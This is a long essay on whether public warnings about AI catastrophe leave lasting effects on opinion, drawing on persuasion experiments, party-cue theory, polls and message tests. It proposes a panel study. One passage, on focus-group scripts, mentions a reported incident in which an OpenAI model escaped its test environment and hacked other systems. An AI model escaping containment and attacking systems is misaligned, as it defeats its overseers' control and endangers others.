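The strongest claim for lasting effects is that some grow over time. During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield tested an army propaganda film on American soldiers. The difference in opinion between viewers and non-viewers was larger nine weeks after the screening than at five days. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people resist the argument at first because they distrust its source, and later remember the argument without connecting it to the source.

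Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 sets of results to see how often a message that people have reason to distrust becomes more persuasive over time. Such messages gained 0.08 standard deviations in persuasion, but people who had received no message moved by the same amount, so on average there was no real gain. Messages from credible sources lost 0.21 standard deviations.

A true gain, of about 0.25, appeared only when several conditions were met. The argument had to be convincing by itself, and the reason for distrust had to be strong enough to cancel its effect at first. Readers had to learn of that reason after reading the argument. They also had to be able and willing to think about the subject, for instance because it affected them personally. Explicit notes that the message was false produced a clearer sleeper effect than doubts about the author did. Coppock saw no sleeper effect in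 any of his 18 experiments, though he grants that they probably lacked the right conditions.

Warnings from the heads of AI companies seem unlikely to become more persuasive over time as distrust of the speaker fades. A reader may suspect that someone who sells AI has business reasons for calling it powerful and dangerous, but Kumkale and Albarracín found no gain when the reason for distrust came before the message. A headline about Amodei's essay names him before it gives any of his reasons.

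### Weak views are easier to move in both directions

Most people in early 2023 probably resembled the readers in the credibility experiments who had no earlier opinion. An expert's name influenced those readers more than twice as much as it influenced people with settled views, but the effect also faded more. After two weeks, 47% of the expert's advantage remained among them, compared with 58% among people who already had an opinion.

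Even so, the readers without an earlier opinion ended up with the larger shift, 0.35 against 0.19. A campaigner can expect opinion on a new subject to shift more at first and fall back more steeply, but still end up further from where it started. These figures measure only the difference the messenger makes, and Kumkale and colleagues compared separate studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

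The same lack of firm views makes it easier for the next speaker to change people's minds. A person who became worried because a famous scientist was worried, without taking in the reasons, has little basis for doubting another famous person who says the danger is exaggerated.

This advantage of a new subject is temporary. By the autumn of 2026 many people had formed an opinion about AI, so later warnings reach an audience more like the people who already had opinions, among whom the messenger's initial effect was less than half as large.

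### When repeated warnings add up

Suppose every warning moves opinion by E points on the day, a share a of that lasts, and the rest fades with half-life h. A new warning comes every d days. By then the fading part of the previous warning has shrunk by the factor r = 2^(−d/h), and the one before that by r². Right after the nth warning, the total shift is

S = n × a × E + (1 − a) × E × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

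However many warnings there are, the sum in the last bracket stays below 1 / (1 − r). If nothing lasts, the total can therefore never exceed

E / (1 − 2^(−d/h))

With a half-life of four days, daily messages could build up to 6.3 times the effect of one, and weekly messages to 1.4 times. Among the major warnings listed at the start, the shortest gap was the 29 days between Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. Warnings spaced that far apart could build up to only 1.007 times the effect of one. Each effect would fade almost completely before the next warning, so the shift in opinion after a hundredth warning would be almost the same as after the first.

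If part of each warning's effect lasts, the first term of the formula grows with every warning. Suppose E is 2 points, the national shift in the earlier example, where a warning reached 40% of adults and moved their opinion by 5 points. Suppose also that there is a warning every two months for two years, and that opinion is measured a month after the latest one.

| Lasting share | After 1 warning | After 6 warnings | After 12 warnings |
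|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 7% (climate panel, one message) | 0.15 points | 0.85 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% (op-eds) | 1.0 points | 6.0 points | 12.0 points |

The bottom row is the best case for campaigners, but it is too optimistic because it assumes that a person's twelfth warning works as well as their first. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, the climate panel described earlier, the effects did not add up this way, and three messages moved people no further than one. With that panel's half-life of 3.7 days and lasting share of 7%, the formula predicts that three messages should have moved people 2.2 times as far as one if sent two days apart, and 1.5 times as far if sent a week apart.

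The panel provides much less evidence about the long run. At eight weeks, the formula predicts that 21% of a single message's effect should remain after three messages, compared with 7% after one. If a single message moves people 5 points, the gap is 0.7 points, which a study of 2,588 people had almost no chance of detecting.

Baum and colleagues' marijuana experiment also had too few participants to show whether a second partisan article adds to the effect of the first. They compared people who received an article twice with people who received one only the second time, and found no reliable difference. But random assignment had spread 1,192 people over nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 in any one. The plausible range for the effect of two Fox articles ran from about −5 to almost 6 times the effect of one. They calculated that a simpler experiment with three groups would need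 12,146 people even if the second article worked as well as the first. If it worked half as well, the experiment would need four times as many, nearly 49,000. They concluded that such an experiment is beyond the means of most researchers, which leaves untested whether small effects add up.

The smaller studies have mixed results. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Levendusky in which a second exposure to like-minded news moved people further, though by less than the first, and another by Lecheler and de Vreese in which repetition had no added effect. So and Song showed 845 people repeated messages about limiting climate change and found that repetition made the messages more persuasive to those who already favored the cause. Repeated warnings about AI might likewise increase concern among people who are already worried.

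Under Coppock's model, the effects of repeated messages might not accumulate, because the first message gives a reader a new consideration and two more messages with the same argument can't add it again. If this is right, a later warning adds to the lasting shift only if it contains an argument people have not heard or reaches people the earlier warnings missed.

If warnings shift opinion only by reaching new people, the lasting effect has a ceiling. Suppose each warning reaches 40% of adults, chosen at random each time, and permanently moves a person by 2.5 points, but only the first time they hear one. The share of adults who have heard at least one warning is 40% after one, 64% after two, 78% after three and 92% after five. The lasting national shift is then 1.0, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.3 points, and it can never exceed 2.5. If every warning added the same 1 point, five would produce a shift of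 5 points.

The same people tend to follow the news every time, so the share who have heard at least one warning would grow more slowly than if each warning reached a new audience. A messenger with a different audience, such as a pope, could make it grow faster.

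## The view that experience and party loyalty outweigh warnings

The op-ed and climate experiments followed people who had read a text once or a few times. According to the third view, such texts hardly matter, however long their effects last, and opinion on AI changes permanently only when people encounter AI in their work, their bills or their neighborhood, or when their party takes a side.

The argument is that repetition can keep an effect on opinion from fading. An electricity bill arrives every month, and a graduate who blames AI for a failed job search remembers that grievance with every rejection. Party leaders repeat their positions for years, whereas an open letter gets a few days of headlines. Daily life and party politics provide this repetition without any campaign.

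### Forecasts that left policy preferences alone

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a danger worries people more when it seems close. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three short texts. In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The texts differed only in the predicted arrival date of this "transformative AI", which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and gave their views on limiting automation, retraining workers and a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

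Giving an earlier date for upheaval from AI generally did not increase worry, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Together, the three texts, each with a different date, raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls the increase modest. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable than upheaval within two years.

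With about 610 people per group, any one text would have had to shift a yes-or-no answer by about 5.6 percentage points to produce a significant result. For the three texts combined, the threshold was about 4.6 points. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on policy preferences, but it could easily have missed a shift of 2 or 3 points. Menon and Zhang questioned people only once, so they could not measure how long the extra worry lasted.

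Zhang had already run three similar experiments. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that prepare workers for it.

The average change in opinion can be near zero even when people move in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's probable effects on the labor market. The information reduced their concerns, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they already believed about the future of work.

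In at least one experiment, fear did change policy preferences. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column republished by Naked Capitalism, reports that fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. The workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation.

### A politician's speech and a real petition

A much larger experiment tested political arguments about AI instead of forecasts. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in the weeks before the American election of November 2024.

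Some participants read nothing, and the others read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. Participants who were given a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, which ensured that they had read it.

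Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows the percentage-point change each speech produced.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

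The pessimistic speech, the one most like a warning, increased demand for government action but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, raised support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education by similarly small amounts. This suggests that people were reacting to the subject rather than the argument.

The researchers had posted three real petitions on Change.org, one to match each speech. Nearly 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Just over half of the signers chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not link the signatures to the speeches, so their petition results reflect what people said they would do.

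About two months later, 2,991 participants took a second survey, and the differences in policy preferences had disappeared. This is fairly weak evidence that the effect faded completely, because the survey could have missed a smaller difference. If people from each group were equally likely to return, the pessimistic and control groups would have had to differ by nearly 5 points for the result to be statistically significant. If 44% of the original 6.7-point effect had remained, the average share that lasted in Coppock's experiments, the difference would have been about 3 points, and the survey would probably not have detected it.

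Battiston and colleagues use these results to explain why AI had not divided voters by party. The speeches mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic speech raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. A populist party gains little from an extreme position if its audience moves toward the middle. Mainstream parties have trouble too, because worry about AI did not lead to demand for the redistribution or regulation they usually offer. Nobody yet knows who will gain or lose from AI, so parties do not know which voters to appeal to.

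The explanation has a gap because the experiment tested how people respond to an argument about AI without any party cue. The researchers used a fictitious speaker so that nobody would mistake the speech for a real leader's. The results therefore can't predict what would happen if a real party leader adopted the same argument.

### What happens when party leaders agree or disagree

The standard account of party cues comes from the political scientist John Zaller. In his model, people receive messages from politicians and the news, accept some of them, and answer survey questions from whatever accepted ideas come to mind. They seldom weigh each argument on its merits. Most rely on whether they trust the speaker, and the speakers they trust are usually leaders of their own party.

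Caughey (2013) explains in *Public Opinion*, a lecture for an MIT course, that the model predicts two outcomes. When leaders agree, support for their position increases with political awareness, because better-informed people hear more of the message and have no reason to reject it. When leaders disagree, better-informed people move further apart in their views. Caughey's example is the Vietnam War, where opinion first followed the pattern of agreement but had split between hawks and doves by 1970.

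Some invented numbers show why the split can be invisible in a national poll. Suppose attentive people hear 80% of political messages and inattentive people 20%, and that a person accepts half of the messages from trusted leaders but a tenth of those from the other party. If both parties back a warning about AI, it persuades

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

of attentive people and 10% of inattentive people, whatever their party. Now suppose one party backs the warning and the other argues against it. Among the first party's attentive supporters, 40% accept the warning and 8% accept the counter-message, a net shift of 32 points toward concern. The second party's attentive supporters shift 32 points the other way. The parties end up 64 points apart among attentive people and 16 points apart among inattentive people, while the national average, if the parties are the same size, has not moved.

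Such a split can last because each side now distrusts the other's messages and keeps hearing its own. A single endorsement left no measurable effect in Coppock's experiments, so the theory depends on leaders repeating their position.

A popular leader can have a very large effect on opinion. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, describes President Richard Nixon's surprise announcement of wage and price controls in 1971, which commentators of all political leanings welcomed. Support for controls among Republican activists jumped almost overnight from 37% to 82%. Democratic activists, who already tended to favor controls, hardly changed their views. The public as a whole moved about 10 points within weeks. These figures don't show how long the new opinions lasted.

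Smoking is a better example of lasting change. Hochschild (2012), in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, notes that the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesperson on public health, published reports on the dangers of smoking almost every year for four decades from 1964. Between 1960 and 1990, the share of Americans who linked smoking to cancer rose from about half to nearly all. Supporters of the view that warnings add up can also cite this case, since the government was united on its message and repeated it for decades.

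On climate change, by contrast, the scientific consensus strengthened during the 2000s, yet Hochschild reports that the share of Americans who thought the effects of warming had already begun fell from 61% in 2008 to 49% in 2011. The parties disagreed about climate change, and Zaller's model implies that most people take their cue from the parties.

Zaller has since limited these claims. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012), he accepts evidence that voters adopt their party's position on an issue but give it little weight when they vote. He also thinks that party leaders often choose positions by guessing what the public will want, so voters also influence leaders. In his account, many voters follow neither party closely and instead judge politics by how their own lives are going or care intensely about one narrow issue, which allows for the influence of experience.

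### Signs of a party split over AI

Since 2023, Republicans and Democrats have moved in opposite directions on AI. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, as Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report. The Republican figure had fallen 9 points since 2023, while the Democratic figure had risen 5. If each side makes up about 47% of the public, the combined change is

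0.47 × (−9) + 0.47 × 5 ≈ −1.9 points.

The national figure did fall by 2 points, a change that a reader of the headline number would dismiss as noise.

Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gap was only 1 point for Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. Zaller's model would predict this if Republicans were following the president, who embraced the industry but not Anthropic.

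Trust in regulators seems to depend partly on who is in power. In March 2025, early in Donald Trump's second term, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats were more skeptical than Republicans that the government could do so, which Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) presents as a reversal.

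The parties differ far less on policy. After the White House came out against AI regulation in the summer of 2025, majorities in both parties still favored five regulatory proposals before Congress, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to rein in AI, and the parties hardly differed. These results count against the party-cue theory, at least for the period before the president answered the slowdown calls of September 2026. Either most Republicans never heard the White House's position, or many heard it and disagreed.

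### Worry about jobs

Experience should matter most for fears about job loss. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026 and report that 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. This 7-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 | Change |
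|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 |

The largest rise was among adults under 30, many of whom are looking for their first permanent job. Axios links young Americans' attitudes to fears for entry-level work. This pattern fits the view that people change their minds when AI affects their own prospects, as does growing opposition to data centers among people who live near them.

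But using AI tends to make people less worried. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). Job loss worried 54% of people who used AI at work every day and 70% of people who did not use AI at all. Anthropic, which sells AI to employers, acknowledges that other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. For example, enthusiasts are more likely to use the tools in the first place.

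*Rage Against the Machine?* gives better evidence about cause because it reports an experiment. People who received help from generative AI did not come to see their own jobs as more at risk, but they viewed the technology more positively and were less willing to limit its use. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, which suggests that they were thinking about society as well as themselves.

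Experience can push opinion either way. An office worker whose chatbot drafts reports may relax, while a graduate who can't find an office job may become alarmed. The content of the experience may also matter. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

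### Warnings may shape how people read their experience

People rarely see the cause of their own troubles. A graduate who gets no replies to forty applications can't tell whether the reason is AI, high interest rates or a poor résumé, and a household can't tell from its electricity bill how much of an increase is due to data centers. They need an explanation, and warnings about AI provide one.

The polls partly support this reply. Most people over 65 have retired, yet the share of that age group expecting fewer jobs rose 5 points. People who never use AI worry more about job loss than people who use it daily, so much of their worry must come from what they hear or from what happens to others. In 2024, 64% of Americans already expected job losses, although economists looking at data through 2025 found no widespread losses from AI. Axios attributes some of the apprehension to AI executives'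 own predictions.

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a message had this kind of influence, at least briefly. The pessimistic speech increased the share of people who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points, nearly twice its effect on demand for intervention. It seems to have changed the reasons people gave more than the conclusions they reached. Someone who later loses a job may recall that reason even after the first effect on opinion has faded, but this is speculation because the researchers did not follow up people who lost jobs.

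Older research also suggests that experts can shift opinion without any change in people's own lives. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, compared the content of American television news with changes in policy preferences from one survey to the next. News commentators and experts moved the public toward their positions, and popular presidents tended to do the same. Interest groups tended to push opinion away. People could see the heads of AI companies as experts or as an interest group, and this may decide whether the companies' warnings persuade them.

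*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in several countries and found that those who considered AI riskier were more supportive of safety-oriented regulation. A warning that made AI seem riskier might therefore increase support for regulation. However, the survey finding is only a correlation, and Menon and Zhang's participants became more concerned without changing their policy preferences.

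Zaller's revised account suggests that warnings could also affect opinion through parties. If politicians choose positions by guessing what voters will come to want, a warning can influence them before it changes the polls. Their new position then becomes a party cue, and an analyst would credit the party with a change in opinion that began with the warning.

A direct test would randomly give some people a warning, then wait to see whether those who later lost a job were more likely to blame AI and to want government action than people who lost a job without having been warned. It would need a very large panel. If 5% of participants lost a job within a year, a panel of 10,000 would include only 500 such people. With 250 in each group, the groups would have to differ by almost 9 percentage points for a statistically significant result.

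## Experiments with messages about AI catastrophe

Since late 2022, researchers and campaign groups have tested messages about AI catastrophe, mostly on Americans who take paid online surveys. Right after reading or watching a message, people usually rated the danger somewhat higher. The same people were rarely surveyed again later.

### One argument at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated it and gave the estimate again.

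Before the argument, the average estimate was 24% and the median 11%. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it. In a poll of 500, that means about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. The average rise was 1.3 points. If both directions were equally likely, a gap as wide as the one between 100 and 75 would occur about 6% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that the researchers introduced as a reason to fear AI, though it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. How compelling people find an argument is evidently a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

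In an earlier round, the researchers had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. After the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The sample was small, but the result matters for real warnings because news stories about them often quote a skeptic.

The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable.

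### Articles, videos and headlines

Longer material produced larger changes. Otto (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, summarizes a test by a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks. In December 2022, it showed each of 500 Americans and Dutch people one of ten articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time.

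The second measure probably overstates the effect, because someone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity is likely to name AI when asked what could end humanity, even if the video didn't persuade them. The scoring also treated any fall as "no effect", although in the AI Impacts poll three people moved down for every four who moved up. There was no comparison group that saw something unrelated.

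Two randomized experiments avoid that last problem. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

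The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. The experiments gave little support to critics' fear that such stories distract people from present harms. In one study, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result, but the drop did not recur in the next, larger study. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

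The other randomized experiment tested tone. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an account of a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risk. One focused on the dangers, one on promising ways to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The article on the dangers raised perceived risk the most. It cut the share of people who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's and raised the share who called it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%.

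All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were not significant. The fearful article produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. By contrast, forecasts of job losses did not change policy preferences in Menon and Zhang's experiment. One possible reason is that the hopeful article made regulation seem more likely to work, but Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

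Some evidence suggests that people accept the general alarm more readily than the specific claim about losing control. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on severe AI risks (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Afterwards, readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, meaning that a real change predicted the answers that many times better than no change did.

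The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, possibly because the survey used different statements about control before and after the reading. The researchers also found little or no change in whether people expected AI to replace human workers.

Smaller tests provide little further evidence. In a pilot by Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article. Field found a slight trend toward concern among 111 experts, but it was not statistically significant.

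### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote it, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised objections in a 35-minute conversation with him, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 attendees who completed a survey before and after the event.

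The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants chose among seven ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which can happen when a few people cross the 60% line. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

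| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, even though all the groups started with similar estimates. This fits Coppock's idea that people respond to considerations that are new to them. But these newcomers had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll of voters in July 2023.

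Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the rise would look larger than it was. Some attendees may also have felt they should give a higher number after hearing the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group, and because there was no later survey, it is unknown what the newcomers thought by April.

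### Does it matter who gives the warning?

None of these studies put different names on the same text, which would be a clean test, but some offer hints. The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit behind the 2022 test, repeated it in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items. Its measure of awareness rose for 52% of those who read an article in The Economist and for about 30% of those who saw a Fox News article or video. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, compared with about 58% for Fox.

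With 50 people per item, two items must differ by about 19 points to be significantly different. The Economist's lead over Fox exceeds that, but it is the largest of 21 possible comparisons. The items also differed in length, argument and speaker. A commenter on Otto's summary noted that people on Prolific, the survey platform the Observatory used, are unusually liberal and educated, and so likely to discount Fox.

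In the AI Impacts polls, an argument that cited expert opinion was the worst of eleven at raising participants' estimates of the risk. One reader of the write-up suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction. Participants' average estimate was 24%, so many of them may have moved down toward the experts.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the names with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. They report a "sizable persuasive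 effect", and most participants had not heard of the incident before.

The incident may well be more persuasive than the executives, but the researchers also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign participants to scripts. Participants in the July round supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Surveys of trust suggest which other messengers to test. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans looking for guidance on AI safety trust university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, though one in five trusted nobody. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that American adults view AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they think AI science has unintended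 consequences.

### Choosing a message is different from changing one's mind

Some campaigners have concluded that they should stop talking about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues for this, citing a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked AI low among important problems, but 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The survey measured opinion in one month and tested no messages, so it cannot show how messages affect opinion.

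The message test covered only the United States. In October 2025, 1,063 people each saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest.

This method ranks messages well, but it forces people to put something last, so even the bottom message could move opinion, while the top one might not. The researchers did not measure attitudes before and after or include a control group. The music decoy from AI Impacts shows that a compelling message is not always persuasive. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, but asking people to judge that can be misleading. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one.

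Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that talk of extinction makes people defensive because it reminds them of death, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Johanna's frightening article raised perceived risk more than the hopeful one did, which counts against a strong version of the theory, at least in the minutes after reading.

### Who went back to ask again

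None of the tests on the general public questioned the same people again at a later date.

| Study | People | Comparison group | Same people asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | about 570 | Decoy argument | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 and 2023 | 850 | None | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | No headlines | No |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Control group | No |
| Hou and colleagues, texts on AI dangers | 97 | None | No |
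| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, message test | 1,063 | None | No |

The Existential Risk Observatory did repeat one question. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share of Americans who, without prompting, list AI among three likely causes of human extinction. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. But each figure comes from a new sample, so the series cannot show whether earlier participants stayed worried.

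The closest thing to a follow-up involved AI researchers. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes 40- to 60-minute interviews with 97 of them in early 2022 about why advanced AI might be dangerous. Five to six months later, the interviewer emailed 86 of them to ask whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said yes, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. The answers are a hopeful sign for long conversations, but they are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and we can't tell from them which beliefs changed or by how much.

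Every estimate of how long the effect of a warning about AI catastrophe lasts therefore comes from research on other subjects. Otto's summary cites earlier research that found about half of such effects persist. If half of the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's first test persisted, 3.4 points would remain. If only 7% persisted, as in the climate panel, about 0.5 points would remain. The test is equally consistent with both, and there is no better evidence that the effects of these warnings fade than that they last. Battiston and colleagues did question people again after two months, but the speeches in their study were about jobs and working conditions.

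*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) shows that long follow-ups are feasible. Researchers reached 2,782 people again five to ten months after a conversation in which an AI or a human had tried to change their minds. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers would first ask a large national sample about AI and several other issues, then randomly assign people to one of five groups. Three groups would read the same article about losing control of AI, credited to a university scientist in one group, the head of an AI company in another and a religious leader in the third. A fourth group would read a version that opens with a real incident and names no one. The fifth would read something unrelated.

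Follow-ups would come after one week, two months and six months. The first would detect a rapid fade, since only 30% of the fading part would remain by then if its half-life were four days. The later two would distinguish a slow fade from a lasting change. With a half-life of 27 days, 21% of the fading part would remain after two months but only 1% after six, so nearly all of any remaining shift would be lasting.

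The number of people needed in each group depends on the gap, g, that researchers hope to detect. If g is in standard deviations and r is the correlation between a person's first and last answers, an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about

n = 2 × (1 − r²) × (2.8 / g)²

The table assumes a correlation of 0.6 and a first effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which is roughly what Hoes and Gilardi found if answers on their scale have a standard deviation of about one point.

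| Share of the effect left after six months | Gap left | People who must return in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (op-eds) | 0.125 | about 640 |
| 22% (Coppock's national samples) | 0.055 | about 3,300 |
| 14% (conversations with an AI) | 0.035 | about 8,200 |
| 7% (climate panel, one message) | 0.0175 | about 33,000 |

Researchers would have to recruit 27,500 people for 3,300 to return in each of five groups if 40% drop out. That would be enough to confirm or rule out persistence like that of the op-eds, but not to distinguish 7% persistence from zero. Detecting differences between messengers would require even larger samples. If one speaker's initial effect were 0.1 standard deviations larger than another's and 22% of that difference lasted, detecting it after six months would take about 21,000 people per group. It is more realistic to compare messengers in the one-week survey.

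The follow-ups should look like ordinary surveys on many topics, so that people do not connect them with the article and then answer out of politeness. They should also ask what people have since heard about AI, because the comparison group will be reading the news too. Each participant could also receive a personal link to a real petition, which would show whether the people who became more worried were the ones who signed.

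## Public concern after the scientists' warnings of 2023

There are almost no follow-up surveys, so evidence on public opinion after the real warnings of 2023 has to come from ordinary polls. Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics, points out that few polls repeat a question for years, but three American series do so often enough to be useful. The first tracks whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI, the second tracks fear that AI will end the human race, and the third tracks the belief that AI does more harm than good.

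Only the question about concern and excitement was asked before the warnings. The extinction series starts twelve days after the pause letter, and the harm series starts in 2023, so both can show whether concern later fell but not how much the warnings had raised it.

### A step that held

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists every result from the longest polling series. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

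| Interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
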